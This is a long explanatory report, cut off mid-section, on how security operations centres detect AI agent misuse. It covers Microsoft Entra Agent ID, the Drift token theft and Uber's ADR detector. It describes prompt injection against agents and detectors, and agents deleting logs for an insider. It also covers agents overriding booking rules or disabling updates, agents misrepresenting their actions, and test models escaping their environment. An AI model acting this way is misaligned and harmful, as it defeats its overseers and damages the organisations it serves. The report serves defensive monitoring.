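# Alerting on AI agents in security operations: correlating actions, permissions and infrastructure data

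## How security operations centres work and where AI agents fit

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to incidents. Some organisations staff their own SOC and others hire an outside provider. The team works mostly from logs, which are records that systems keep of events such as logins, opened files and network connections. SOCs developed their methods to monitor people, their devices, and programs that repeat the same steps on every run. Many organisations now also run AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools to reach a goal. Existing methods only partly fit these agents because they hold credentials like employees but work unattended like programs.

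### From log entry to containment

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, someone signs in to a company's remote-access service at 03:12 with an accounts clerk's correct password, from a country where the clerk has never worked. Twenty minutes later, a scripting tool starts on a file server under the clerk's account and begins copying folders.

The remote-access service writes a log entry for the sign-in (account, time, source address, success) and forwards it to the company's security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs from many sources and runs detection rules over them. The rules only work if the entries are comparable. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security guidance, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), gives the examples of one product labelling the source address "src_ip" while another uses "sourceAddress", and of logs arriving from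 different time zones. The logs also have to be complete. If a company forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that check accounts and passwords, the SIEM can't detect what happens on the other two.

The scripting tool appears in a different record, kept by endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on laptops and servers. This software logs which programs start and what launched them, and it can block a program or cut a machine off from the network. But the scripting tool is a legitimate part of the operating system, and administrators use it every day. Intruders favour such tools for that reason, a practice security teams call "living off the land". So neither the EDR record nor the sign-in proves much on its own.

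A detection rule can correlate records, which means joining records from different sources that concern the same actor, credential or event. For example, a rule might make the SIEM raise an alert when an account signs in from a new country and starts a scripting tool on a server within the hour. The SIEM can also compare activity with a baseline, a model of an actor's normal behaviour, and flag a clerk who opens the file server at night for the first time.

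The alert joins a queue, where an analyst triages it by deciding whether to close, investigate or escalate it. In this case the analyst investigates by checking what the script copied and where it sent the files, then phones the clerk, who was asleep at 03:12. According to the guidance, security teams need the authority to ask users about their behaviour, and many investigations probably end with such a call. The SOC then contains the incident by revoking the account's credentials, isolating the file server and blocking the outside address.

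Some of these steps come from a playbook, a predefined response sequence that people or software can run. Software that runs playbooks is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). The Australian Signals Directorate is cautious about SOAR because a badly configured platform can mistake regular behaviour for an incident and isolate systems that people need. Its guidance therefore puts effective log analysis ahead of automated response.

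### False positives, precision and recall

Suppose the SIEM examines 10,000 sessions in a week, of which 20 belong to an attacker. A detection rule raises 100 alerts. Fifteen identify attacker sessions, and the other 85 are false positives, alerts raised when there was no incident. The rule also misses five attacker sessions, which are false negatives.

Precision is the share of alerts that are right, so a rule that raises 100 alerts, 15 of them right, has a precision of 15%. Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert, so if there were 20 attacks and the rule caught 15, its recall is 75%. If the team loosens the rule, it might get 400 alerts and catch 18 of the 20 attacks. Recall would rise to 90%, but precision would fall to 4.5%, and analysts would have to read 300 more alerts to catch three more attacks.

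The original rule flagged fewer than 1% of harmless sessions (85 of 9,980), but most of its alerts were still false because harmless sessions outnumber attacks by about 500 to one. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate under 1% for a product whose alerts are mostly false. Recall is harder to check because, outside a test with planted attacks, nobody knows how many attacks the rule missed. Recall figures from live operations therefore deserve some suspicion.

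### Agents, tool calls and sessions

Automation is not new to SOCs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that code-based systems have run automated work for well over a decade. It distinguishes agents by their capacity to make decisions and act with limited human supervision towards complex goals. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) places AI systems on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 2 the software calls tools by preset logic, while at level 3 it plans, acts and revises its plan with little oversight. A SOC's serious difficulties begin at level 3, because nobody has set out the sequence of steps beforehand.

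An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is a request to a program, file system or service outside the model. An agent session covers an instruction, the tool calls that follow and their results. If a manager tells an agent to find last quarter's unpaid invoices and remind the customers, the session might contain one query to the accounting system, one look at the contracts folder and forty emails. The SOC receives these as 42 records from three systems. Unless something links the records, the SOC cannot tell from the emails that they came from one instruction.

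Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for discovering and using outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). According to the project's release notes, its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though downloads are only a rough measure of use.

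The same notes include a sample tool call, which illustrates the data a SOC has to work with. The request names the method (a tool call), the tool ("search"), the argument ("otters") and the client software that sent it ("my-app", version 1.0). Since the July 2026 version of the protocol, the method and tool name also appear in the request's headers, which helps monitoring because a network gateway can read them without opening the body. However, the client supplies its own name, and the sample has no field for the person who gave the instruction. Investigators have to link the request to that person using other data, usually the access token.

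The July version also made sessions harder to reconstruct. Previously, a server could issue a session identifier that the client repeated on every request. The new version removes the identifier so that any server can handle any request. A SOC that used the identifier to group tool calls now needs a substitute, perhaps the agent's own trace or a handle created by the application, which the release notes suggest for servers that must carry state between calls.

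### Employee, service account and agent

The closest comparisons for an agent are an employee and a service account, which belongs to a program and which no person operates day to day, but neither fits completely. The agent column below draws mainly on Booth and colleagues and on the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote. The other two columns describe typical cases.

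| | Employee | Service account running a fixed program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Moderate; work habits give a usable baseline | High; same steps until someone changes the code | Low; the same prompt can lead to different actions |
| Speed | Human pace | Machine pace, on a known path | Machine pace, on a path it chooses as it runs |
| Permissions | Follow the job, and tend to pile up | A fixed set for one task | Its own, a shared account's or a user's; hard to limit in advance |
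| Accountability | The person | The program's owner | Spread over user, owner, developer and sometimes other agents |
| Records | Logins and application logs; the person can also explain | Short and repetitive | Long and loosely structured, or hard to tell from the user's own |

The permissions row involves an unsolved problem. Under the principle of least privilege, an account gets only the minimum access its task requires. Booth and colleagues ask the public, as an open question, how to establish that minimum when an agent's required actions are not fully predictable at deployment. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments received, and NCCoE is accepting further feedback on a rolling basis.

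Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security vendor CrowdStrike, told the news site VentureBeat at the RSA security conference in 2026 that default logs do not show whether a person or an agent is running the person's browser. He recommends checking the process tree, the EDR record of which program launched which. The user is probably a person if the desktop launched the browser, and an agent if an AI application did. CrowdStrike sells the product that reads the tree, so Zaitsev has an interest in recommending this method, but it is simple enough to check. It works only on machines where the organisation has EDR installed, and an agent that runs on a provider's servers leaves no process tree on those machines.

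VentureBeat reviewed what vendors announced at the conference and found that none offered a ready-made baseline of normal agent behaviour. It did not test the products, and vendors may have added one since.

Analysts also have no good equivalent of the phone call to the clerk. An agent will answer if asked why it did something, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may misrepresent their actions. They recommend several independent monitoring systems that check an agent's reports against system logs.

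### Three situations behind the same alert

When an agent's account opens a folder of personnel files for the first time, at least three explanations are possible, and each calls for a different response.

An attacker may have misled the agent, usually through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them. The five countries' guidance gives the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Web pages and other outside sources can also contain such instructions. Revoking the agent's credentials stops the immediate damage, but the instructions remain where another agent could read them, so the SOC also has to find them.

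The agent may also have exceeded its task without an attacker's involvement. The guidance describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent meets the literal goal but defeats its purpose. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) relays an ABC News report of a small case at an Australian gym. An AI assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this and the agent could not undo it. A SOC that hunts for an intruder in such a case will waste its time, because the fix is to change the agent's instructions and permissions.

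The last possibility is that the agent belongs to an attacker who has obtained a valid credential. The SOC then has much less evidence, because it cannot read the agent's prompts or session and has only its own logs and network records. It cannot switch the agent off, but it can revoke the credential and close the attacker's point of entry.

One event can fall under two of these headings, depending on the organisation. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in July 2026 models under test at OpenAI left their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI therefore had agents exceeding their task, while Hugging Face had an outside attacker.

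### When a valid login and a permitted action are an incident

A login verifies that a credential is genuine, and an access check verifies that the account is allowed to take the requested action. Neither tests whether anyone with authority wanted the action done. This matters little for a fixed program, because its purpose is written into its code, but it can matter a lot for an agent.

The guidance from the five countries illustrates this with invented scenarios. In one, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit log looks legitimate and no alert fires. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged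 party to act for them. In another scenario, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent, which has write access to the file system, deletes the logs.

One remedy in the guidance is to check authorisation again at every request, since an attacker can exploit a decision that the system made once at start-up and never revisited. This would help against outdated permissions, but it would not protect the firewall logs, because the agent had permission to delete them. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes how several permitted steps can combine into an outcome nobody intended. It argues that organisations should record why each action was allowed and what the agent had read before it acted.

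Insiders have always been able to misuse access they legitimately hold, and the clerk's case also began with a valid login. Prompt injection changes the attacker's starting point. The intruder in the clerk's case needed the password, but someone who can get text in front of an agent may need no credential at all. The SOC will then find no stolen password or strange login, only an account doing things it is allowed to do. A rule that looks only for failed logins and refused requests would miss this, though a baseline can still flag an unusual volume or an unfamiliar folder. VentureBeat's claim that without deep endpoint visibility a compromised agent making an approved request "fires zero alerts" is therefore too strong as a general rule.

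### Monitoring agents and employing them

Vendors use the phrase "agentic SOC" loosely, and it tends to blur two activities. One is monitoring the agents that an organisation's staff and systems run, which is the main concern here. The other is using agents to do the SOC's own work. (To add to the confusion, security teams have long called the EDR program on a laptop an "agent", although it contains no language model.)

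Agents that do SOC work read alerts, gather the surrounding logs, and recommend or take a response. According to Lazer and colleagues, older monitoring applies fixed rules to a predefined stream of data, while an agent can widen its search to related users and machines and fetch more logs when an early sign warrants it. At the 2026 RSA conference, Cisco and Splunk announced six agents for Splunk's SIEM, including one for triage and one for guided response, although VentureBeat reported that five of the six would stay in alpha or prerelease through June.

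The two activities overlap because a SOC agent is itself an agent with credentials. It also reads material from attackers, such as phishing emails, malware and log entries that contain whatever text an intruder typed. In guidance for defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that poorly governed AI systems can open new attack paths through excessive access, untrusted inputs or automated actions without safeguards. A triage agent with the power to isolate machines could have all of these problems. Booth and colleagues list security agents as a separate use case with elevated risk, because such agents draw on many connected systems and read sensitive data.

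## Microsoft Entra Agent ID and the Drift token theft: linking actions to permissions

When an agent takes a permitted action that nobody wanted, an analyst has to trace the action to the permission that allowed it and find out which identity held that permission, who granted it, and for what purpose. How much of this information is in the logs depends mostly on how the agent got its access.

### Own identity, shared account or delegated access

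Suppose a company runs an agent that reads customer records and writes short briefings for salespeople before their calls. If the company gives the agent its own identity, the agent signs in with a secret or a certificate. The log entries then record the agent's identity but not that of the salesperson who asked for the briefing, because she took no part in the sign-in.

A shared account is easier to set up because the agent uses a service account or API key (a password for programs) that other programs already use. If five programs share a key, their log entries can look identical, and revoking the key stops all five. BankInfoSecurity's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026) gives shared keys as one reason organisations struggle to tell which agent acted and what data it read. Source addresses and timing may narrow the search but won't always identify the agent.

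With delegated access, the agent works with the salesperson's own permissions. This usually runs through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without handing over the password:

1. The salesperson clicks "connect", and the program sends her to a sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants, such as reading contacts.
2. She signs in, with a second factor if the company requires one, and agrees to the list. OAuth's term for this is consent. An administrator can often consent for everyone at once.
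3. The sign-in service issues an access token, which the program attaches to each request and which usually expires within hours. It often also issues a refresh token, which lasts much longer.
4. When the access token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get a new one. The salesperson doesn't need to be there.

The service that receives an access token checks that the token is valid and covers the requested data. It usually doesn't check who is presenting it, so a thief with a copy can get the same data as the agent. Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop the thief, because the salesperson already completed it when she consented, perhaps a year earlier.

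Delegated access also makes it harder to tell who did what. The audit log records the salesperson's consent, but the agent's later actions can appear under her name. An analyst can establish that she connected the agent in March, but not whether she asked for the 4,000 records it read in August. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that more than two-thirds of organisations cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

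### What Microsoft Entra records about an agent

Microsoft Entra ID is the directory and sign-in service that companies use to manage their Microsoft accounts and permissions. Entra Agent ID, an addition that is now generally available, gives agents a separate kind of identity. Microsoft describes an Agent ID as a service principal (the account an application has in a company's directory) with an "Agent" subtype. It signs in the same way as an older application, but administrators can now recognise the agent, write rules for it and monitor it separately.

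An agent starts from a blueprint, a template a company can use to create many agents. Each running agent gets its own agent identity. Some also get a user account, which lets them act as a user with delegated permissions. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, agent identities cannot ask a user for consent on screen. Someone has to authorise their delegated permissions in advance through the blueprint, so an analyst should look for the grant there.

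Entra's audit log, which records changes to the directory, has no separate section for agents. According to Microsoft, a blueprint's activity appears as application events, an agent identity's as service principal events and an agent user account's as user events. A search of user events will therefore return activity by both agents and staff. The "agentType" field distinguishes them, since any value other than "notAgentic" means that an agent was involved. The "blueprintId" field identifies the blueprint, or template, an agent was built from, which helps if a fault in the template affects every agent built from it.

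Scripts that teams write themselves could miss the agent accounts that look most like people's if their requests lack a particular header. Microsoft's API returns some of the newer values, including the one that marks an agent's user account, only when the request includes that header.

Sign-ins are more scattered. Microsoft describes four types in Entra: interactive user, non-interactive user, service principal and managed identity (an account whose credentials Microsoft's cloud manages). Agents can appear in all four, because some act for a user and others act on their own behalf. The older view of the log covers only interactive user sign-ins, so it would omit most agent activity. The admin centre has an "Is Agent" filter that works across all four types.

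Suppose the sales agent, using its own identity, opens a folder of personnel files at 10:42. The sign-in log shows that the agent got a token for the file service, and the directory lists the agent's blueprint and, if the company named one, its sponsor, the person responsible for it. The file service's log lists the files, and the agent's session record, if anyone kept one, contains the instruction that led the agent to open them. The analyst has to match the sign-in log, file log and session record by identity and time. If six salespeople had requests running at 10:42, any of the six requests could be the source. Agent ID reliably identifies the agent, but the company still has to record which person's request led to which tool call.

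### Risk signals for agents

Entra ID Protection, a paid service, builds a baseline for each agent and flags deviations from it. Microsoft lists six detections:

- The agent tries to reach resources it doesn't usually access.
- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach something it has no permission for.
- It signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky.
- Its activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft.
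- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised it.

The last of these records a conclusion that a person has already reached, so only five can give a SOC new information. All six are "offline" detections, which Microsoft calculates after the event. A company can use Conditional Access, Entra's system of rules for allowing or blocking access, to block an agent with a high risk level, but the request that first caused the suspicion will normally have gone through by then. Microsoft's documentation gives no precision or recall for any of the detections.

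The baseline is also built from fewer signals than a baseline for people. Microsoft notes that an agent can get a token without the device, location and second-factor signals that Conditional Access normally uses to evaluate human users.

Delegated access creates a gap in the rules too. When an agent acts on behalf of a person, it exchanges that person's token for a new one that works with the target service, and Conditional Access checks the exchange. But according to the change tracker *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the rules treat the user as the subject of that token, so a rule that targets agent identities doesn't apply. A company could have a rule that blocks all high-risk agents, and it would still not block the sales agent when it works with a salesperson's permissions. Microsoft offers a separate template for these cases, but an administrator has to know to use it.

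### Agents created before Agent ID

All of this depends on the agent having an Agent ID. Graewer pointed out in *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel* (June 2026) that many agents don't have one. His post is on Microsoft's community forum and isn't a company statement, but Microsoft's documentation confirms the main point. The agents he calls "classic" sign in as ordinary applications, either because they were built before Agent ID was switched on or because the company that wrote them never registered them. ID Protection and Conditional Access for agents don't cover them.

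Many agents come from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, which began automatically creating agent identities for new agents on 18 March 2026. Microsoft says that Entra treats agents created before then as standard applications, not as AI agents. Presumably the audit log therefore wrongly marks them "notAgentic", and an analyst who filters for agents would miss them.

Graewer argues that until a company migrates these agents, its SIEM is the only place to detect their suspicious behaviour. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, three tables hold most of the useful data: service principal sign-ins, managed identity sign-ins and the audit log. Entra doesn't send either kind of sign-in to Sentinel by default. If a team doesn't turn this on, a detection rule for sign-ins will search an empty table and never raise an alert, which the team could mistake for a lack of suspicious activity.

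One of the two rules Graewer published detects a new secret or certificate on an application. An attacker who has taken over an administrator's account can add a secret to an existing agent and keep access even after the administrator's password changes. The rule compares the credentials before and after each change and alerts only if one has been added. False positives come from routine renewals and from deployment software that creates credentials. Graewer recommends exempting the accounts that normally make such changes rather than the applications they change, since an attacker could add a key to an exempt application without triggering the alert. The published query keeps only entries with the target type "Application", so a team should test whether it also catches a credential added directly to a service principal.

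The other rule compares the past day's successful sign-ins with the addresses the same application used in the previous 14 days. This suits programs better than people because programs usually connect from the same few places. The rule will raise false alerts if the agent runs on a cloud service that changes its addresses, and Graewer suggests comparing networks instead in that case. He doesn't mention that the query also treats an address as new for only one day before including it in the baseline. If analysts miss the alert that day, the rule stops reporting the address.

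The two rules are probably more useful together. A new credential at 14:00 could be a routine renewal, and a new address at 14:20 could be a server move. If both involve the same agent and no one had planned a change, an analyst should investigate immediately.

None of the six detections on Microsoft's list is for an unfamiliar address, although the one based on known attack patterns might catch some. ID Protection for agents also requires a paid licence. This doesn't fit Graewer's description of the address rule as a replacement for something newer agents get "for free". Companies may want to run the rule on newer agents as well.

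### How a SOC can find the older agents

Copilot Studio adds tags to the service principals it creates. Microsoft considers "AgentCreatedBy:CopilotStudio" the most reliable, and another tag contains the agent's own identifier, which the SOC can use to look up its name, status and last publication date. The agent registry also marks older agents with "Has Agent ID: No". For each of these agents, the SOC should record its permissions, its data connections and anything that depends on it, because switching it off later could break a business process.

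Microsoft suggests retiring agents that have not signed in for 30 days or more. It chose that threshold because Entra keeps sign-in records for 30 days by default. An agent that runs once a quarter would therefore look abandoned. A company that keeps its logs longer in a SIEM can check further back.

Home-made agents are harder to find because they don't carry these tags. Graewer suggests listing every service principal that gained a credential in the past 90 days and starting with those with sensitive permissions. Someone then has to ask the owners what each one does, since a language model and a ten-year-old script can sign in with the same kind of secret. Agents that run on employees' laptops and never register with the directory won't appear in any of these lists, so a SOC has to recognise them by their behaviour.

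The gap has narrowed since June, when Microsoft had no automated way to convert a Copilot Studio agent. It advised companies to rebuild moderately used agents by hand and leave critical ones alone until a safer method existed. The change tracker *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records that self-service migration began on 24 August 2026 and automatic migration in September. Microsoft has said that agents will keep their identifiers and continue to run during automatic migration, which should avoid most of the disruption that manual rebuilding caused. Companies that wrote their own agents still have to create the new identities and change the code themselves. In the meantime, they have what Microsoft calls, in its deployment guidance, two parallel systems of identity governance.

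### The theft of Drift's tokens

A data theft in August 2025 showed the danger of valid but poorly monitored tokens. An attacker stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to customers' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records and support cases.

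*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the account by Google's threat-intelligence group, which calls the attacker UNC6395. The theft began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce system. It then retrieved details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, and requested up to 10,000 support cases at a time. Afterwards it searched the stolen data for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials that might give access to more systems. It deleted its query jobs to hide its activity, but the logs remained.

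Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the earliest known theft. On 28 August Google widened its warning, because the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then told customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. To follow this advice quickly, a company needed a list of everything it had connected to Drift.

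Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the number that actually lost data may be lower. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI* reports a similar scale but also relies on Google, so it isn't an independent count. Google is also connected to the investigation, because Salesloft hired Google's subsidiary Mandiant to help with it.

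The attacker had the agent's tokens and could write its own queries, so it had no need to trick the agent. Nothing in Google's account suggests that it manipulated Drift's language model. Prompt filters and records of the agent's conversations would not have helped. To a Salesforce customer, the theft looked like a familiar application reading data it had permission to read.

### Which changes could have raised an alert

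The permission stayed the same, but its use changed in several ways. Google published 20 IP addresses from the attack, and 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A sales application has no obvious reason to connect through Tor, so a rule that alerted on Tor connections would probably have had high precision. The other two addresses belonged to the cloud providers DigitalOcean and Amazon. They are weaker evidence because legitimate software often runs there too, and they would have stood out only in comparison with Drift's usual addresses.

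The client software changed as well. Programs usually send a short name with each request, and the attacker's names included "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0" and the standard names of two Python tools. If Drift had always used a different name, this change would have been an early clue that was easy to check. A more careful attacker would have copied Drift's name, so a SOC shouldn't rely on the name alone.

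The attacker counted whole categories of records and then requested thousands, whereas a chat agent that answers website visitors might look up one customer at a time. A SOC could compare the number of records each connected application reads per hour with that application's usual rate. Alerting on volume alone would cause false positives, because sales software also copies data in bulk when it synchronises. A rule that required a new address or client name, followed within an hour by counting queries or an unusually large export, would have fitted the attack much better.

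Such a rule might have raised an alert on 8 August, twelve days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens. This judgement relies on already knowing the attacker's addresses and queries, and it assumes that the SOC had the right logs. Salesforce held the evidence, and Entra's records would have been little help because the stolen tokens gave direct access to Salesforce. Google told victims to check Salesforce's monitoring logs for the account that Drift used, the Drift application's sign-ins and the log of executed queries, and to ask Salesforce support for the attacker's exact queries. A company that had never sent these logs to its SIEM could investigate the theft afterwards but could not have raised an alert during it.

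Salesforce and Salesloft were better placed to detect the theft than any one customer. Each customer could see an odd connection to its own data, but the two companies could in principle see the same few IP addresses using tokens from hundreds of unrelated customers, which no normal use of Drift would explain.

### Access that outlives the task

Drift's tokens worked even when no one was chatting with Drift. Surveys suggest that such standing access is common, but most of these surveys come from companies that sell products to fix it.

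In September, Delinea (2026), which sells software that controls the access of people, machines and agents, published a survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees. The respondents came from eight countries and worked at organisations with at least 500 staff that use AI. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organisations wait for the next audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tool. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* adds that in half of cases the agent works with the permissions of whoever started it. Those may include access from the employee's earlier jobs that is unrelated to the agent's task.

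Eighty-seven percent of the leaders said an AI tool or agent had reached sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. According to Clubic, about three-quarters of them had confirmed it, or roughly 65% of all leaders. The question covered AI tools in general, including chatbots, so the figure for agents alone is unknown.

Detection was slow. Only 19% of respondents noticed the most recent case as it happened and 55% took a day or longer, which leaves about a quarter who noticed later the same day. Detection was probably even slower than this, because respondents could only report a delay for cases they eventually discovered. Only 36% could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

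The survey's main conclusion is that organisations should check access at the moment an agent acts, which is what Delinea's product does. The answers may still be true, but Delinea chose the questions. Respondents also seem to have described their employers too favourably, since 99.7% claimed to have a formal policy on what data AI may access.

Other surveys point in the same direction without really confirming the numbers. In an earlier survey that Delinea (2026) published in March, 59% of organisations said they lacked a workable alternative to standing privileged access for agents and other non-human accounts. Cequence Security, which also sells protection for agents, reported in *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% actually limited agents to that minimum. It also found that 32%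 could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. This sounds faster than Delinea's result, but Cequence asked what organisations were able to do, while Delinea asked what had happened last time.

The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, reports that 68% of organisations detect ordinary identity attacks within 24 hours, compared with about 45% for out-of-scope AI access in Delinea's survey. The size of the gap is uncertain because the samples and questions differ, and a summary on the same SANS page gives 55% for detection. SANS also found that 92% of organisations fail to replace the credentials of non-human accounts every 90 days, which gives a thief plenty of time to use stolen ones.

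Microsoft offers an inactivity policy for abandoned agents, still in preview, which administrators can switch on. It notifies the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. This should clear out forgotten pilots. Cequence found that organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent projects, many with live credentials left behind. But an agent that finished its task in ten minutes could keep its access for another 90 days. The policy also checks only whether the identity is in use, so a thief's sign-ins would count as activity. To stop a theft like Drift's, a company would need permissions that expire with the task, or an alert on how the agent uses them.

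## Uber's detection system for coding agents

Uber has built a system called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), which raises alerts on how AI agents use their access. It mainly monitors coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, which run on employees' computers and can read files, run commands and call internal tools. Li, Hu and colleagues describe the system in *ADR* (2026).

The first recorded coding agent session at Uber dates from December 2024. By April 2025 employees were running at least 100 sessions a day, and by late October at least 10,000. When the paper came out, ADR had been in use for over ten months and had reached more than 7,200 computers.

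### How the sensor rebuilds a session

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a system that software teams use to track work. The agent reads the user's SSH keys, files that let a developer log in to servers without a password, and then makes a web request. EDR software would record a program opening a key file and a laptop contacting a website, which are both routine events on a developer's machine. They look wrong only when compared with the user's instruction, because summarising a ticket shouldn't require the user's keys.

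ADR's sensor gets the instruction from files that the agent applications already keep:

1. Once an hour, a small program on the computer opens the local databases and log files in which Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store their conversations.
2. It joins the scattered entries into sessions, so that each user prompt leads to the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
3. It adds the agent's configuration, including the MCP servers it can call and the software packages on the machine.
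4. It sends the sessions to a central system for analysis. An average run takes 0.182 seconds.

Uber's *ADR Sensor*, the documentation for the public version, includes a sample record with the username, the computer's name, the model, the project folder, the whole conversation, and the arguments and result of every tool call. An analyst can therefore see who asked for what without matching timestamps across several logs.

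The tool calls and results in this record are better evidence than the agent's stated reasoning, which may not be the real cause of its actions. The sensor needs a separate parser for each agent product because each stores its history in its own format. If a vendor changed that format, the parser could stop finding sessions.

### Why Uber preferred a sensor to a network gateway

A company could instead send agents' traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint on the network between an agent and the language model or tools it uses. Li and colleagues accept that a gateway is easier to build, but they object that it requires changes to the agent applications, captures only part of the context, and doesn't work with streaming, in which the model's reply arrives piece by piece.

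The missing context is probably the strongest objection. In the Jira example, a gateway in front of the tools might record the web request but not the instruction to summarise a ticket. If the agent read the key file with a local command, that step might never cross the network. Li and colleagues suggest that MCP could add a "Context/Intent" field, so that each tool call would include the prompt and reasoning behind it.

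The sensor runs once an hour, so it can only report a request afterwards, whereas a gateway can stop it. The sensor also depends on logs stored on the same machine as the agent, so an agent with permission to write to the disk could in principle edit or delete them before the next run.

Agent logs may also leave out much of what happened. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) relays a claim by the security vendor Sysdig that the kernel, the core of the operating system, handles about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. For example, an agent might log the command that runs a test script but not the several other programs the script starts. Sysdig sells a product that monitors the kernel, and the article doesn't explain how the company arrived at the figure. Still, the possible gap is a good reason to keep EDR running alongside a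 sensor like Uber's.

Uber uses gateways for agents that its teams build on an internal platform. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes an engineer who asks one agent to look into a system alert. That agent then passes the work to a second agent. Before each step, a central service issues a new token that names the engineer and every agent involved so far. The token works for one destination and expires within minutes. When the second agent calls a tool, Uber's MCP gateway can check both the engineer's permissions and the agent's.

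This method records which person's request led to each tool call, information that was missing for the sales agent in the previous section. According to Mathew and colleagues, thousands of internal agents use it, and 99% of token exchanges take less than 40 milliseconds. The team first considered a separate proxy between agents, but found that the agent software had to create the context and pass it on. Uber can build this into agents its teams write with its own tools, but it has much less control over Cursor or Claude Code, so reading their logs is a reasonable compromise.

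The Agentic AI Foundation describes further controls in the MCP gateway, which strips personal information from tool outputs and blocks writes to critical services.

### The two tiers of analysis

ADR uses language models to analyze the sessions it collects. Analyzing every session thoroughly would be slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues split the work between two models.

The first tier uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to screen every session for suspicious signs, including phrases typical of prompt injection, requests that involve credentials or permissions, changes of role, and steps that are harmless alone but risky together. The model's instructions are to close only clearly harmless sessions and pass on anything doubtful.

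The second tier uses Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, which can look up three kinds of information:

- It can read a tool's source code to find out what the tool really does, whatever its name or description suggests.
- It can consult a collection of known attack methods, with notes on how to recognise them.
- It can check the company's security policies for rules that the agent may have broken.

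The model decides which of these a case needs. In the Jira example, the first tier should pass the session on because the agent touched credentials. The second tier could then check the code of the tool that made the web request, look for similar attacks and find out whether policy allows an agent to read SSH keys.

Both models read text that an attacker may have written, so a prompt injection could also target the detector. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their safeguards are to keep the prompt and model versions fixed and to run a set of tests before any change. These should catch an update that makes detection worse, but they offer less protection against an attacker who studies the fixed version.

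### Generating attacks before deployment

Uber also has an offline system, the Explorer, which looks for attacks that ADR would miss. One agent creates variants of known attacks, another runs them in an isolated environment, and a third adds the useful ones to the collection that the second tier uses.

The Explorer scores each variant with the formula F = ε × σ × τ^α, where ε is how far the attack progresses, σ is how harmless it appears and τ is how much damage it could do. Uber sets α to 1.2, which gives damage slightly more weight than the other two factors. Doubling τ multiplies the score by about 2.3, compared with 2 for ε or σ.

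The highest-scoring variants survive and produce the next round. To guarantee that the search ends, the share that survives, multiplied by the number of new variants from each survivor, must stay below one. For example, if 30% survive and each produces three variants, every round is 10% smaller than the one before. The search may still end without finding the most dangerous attacks.

### Results on Uber's benchmark

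To test ADR, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called ADR-Bench. It has 302 tasks, of which 42 are malicious and 260 harmless, and an average task involves 28.5 tool calls. The attacks cover 17 techniques and include policy violations as well as deliberate sabotage. The team ran three other detectors on the same tasks:
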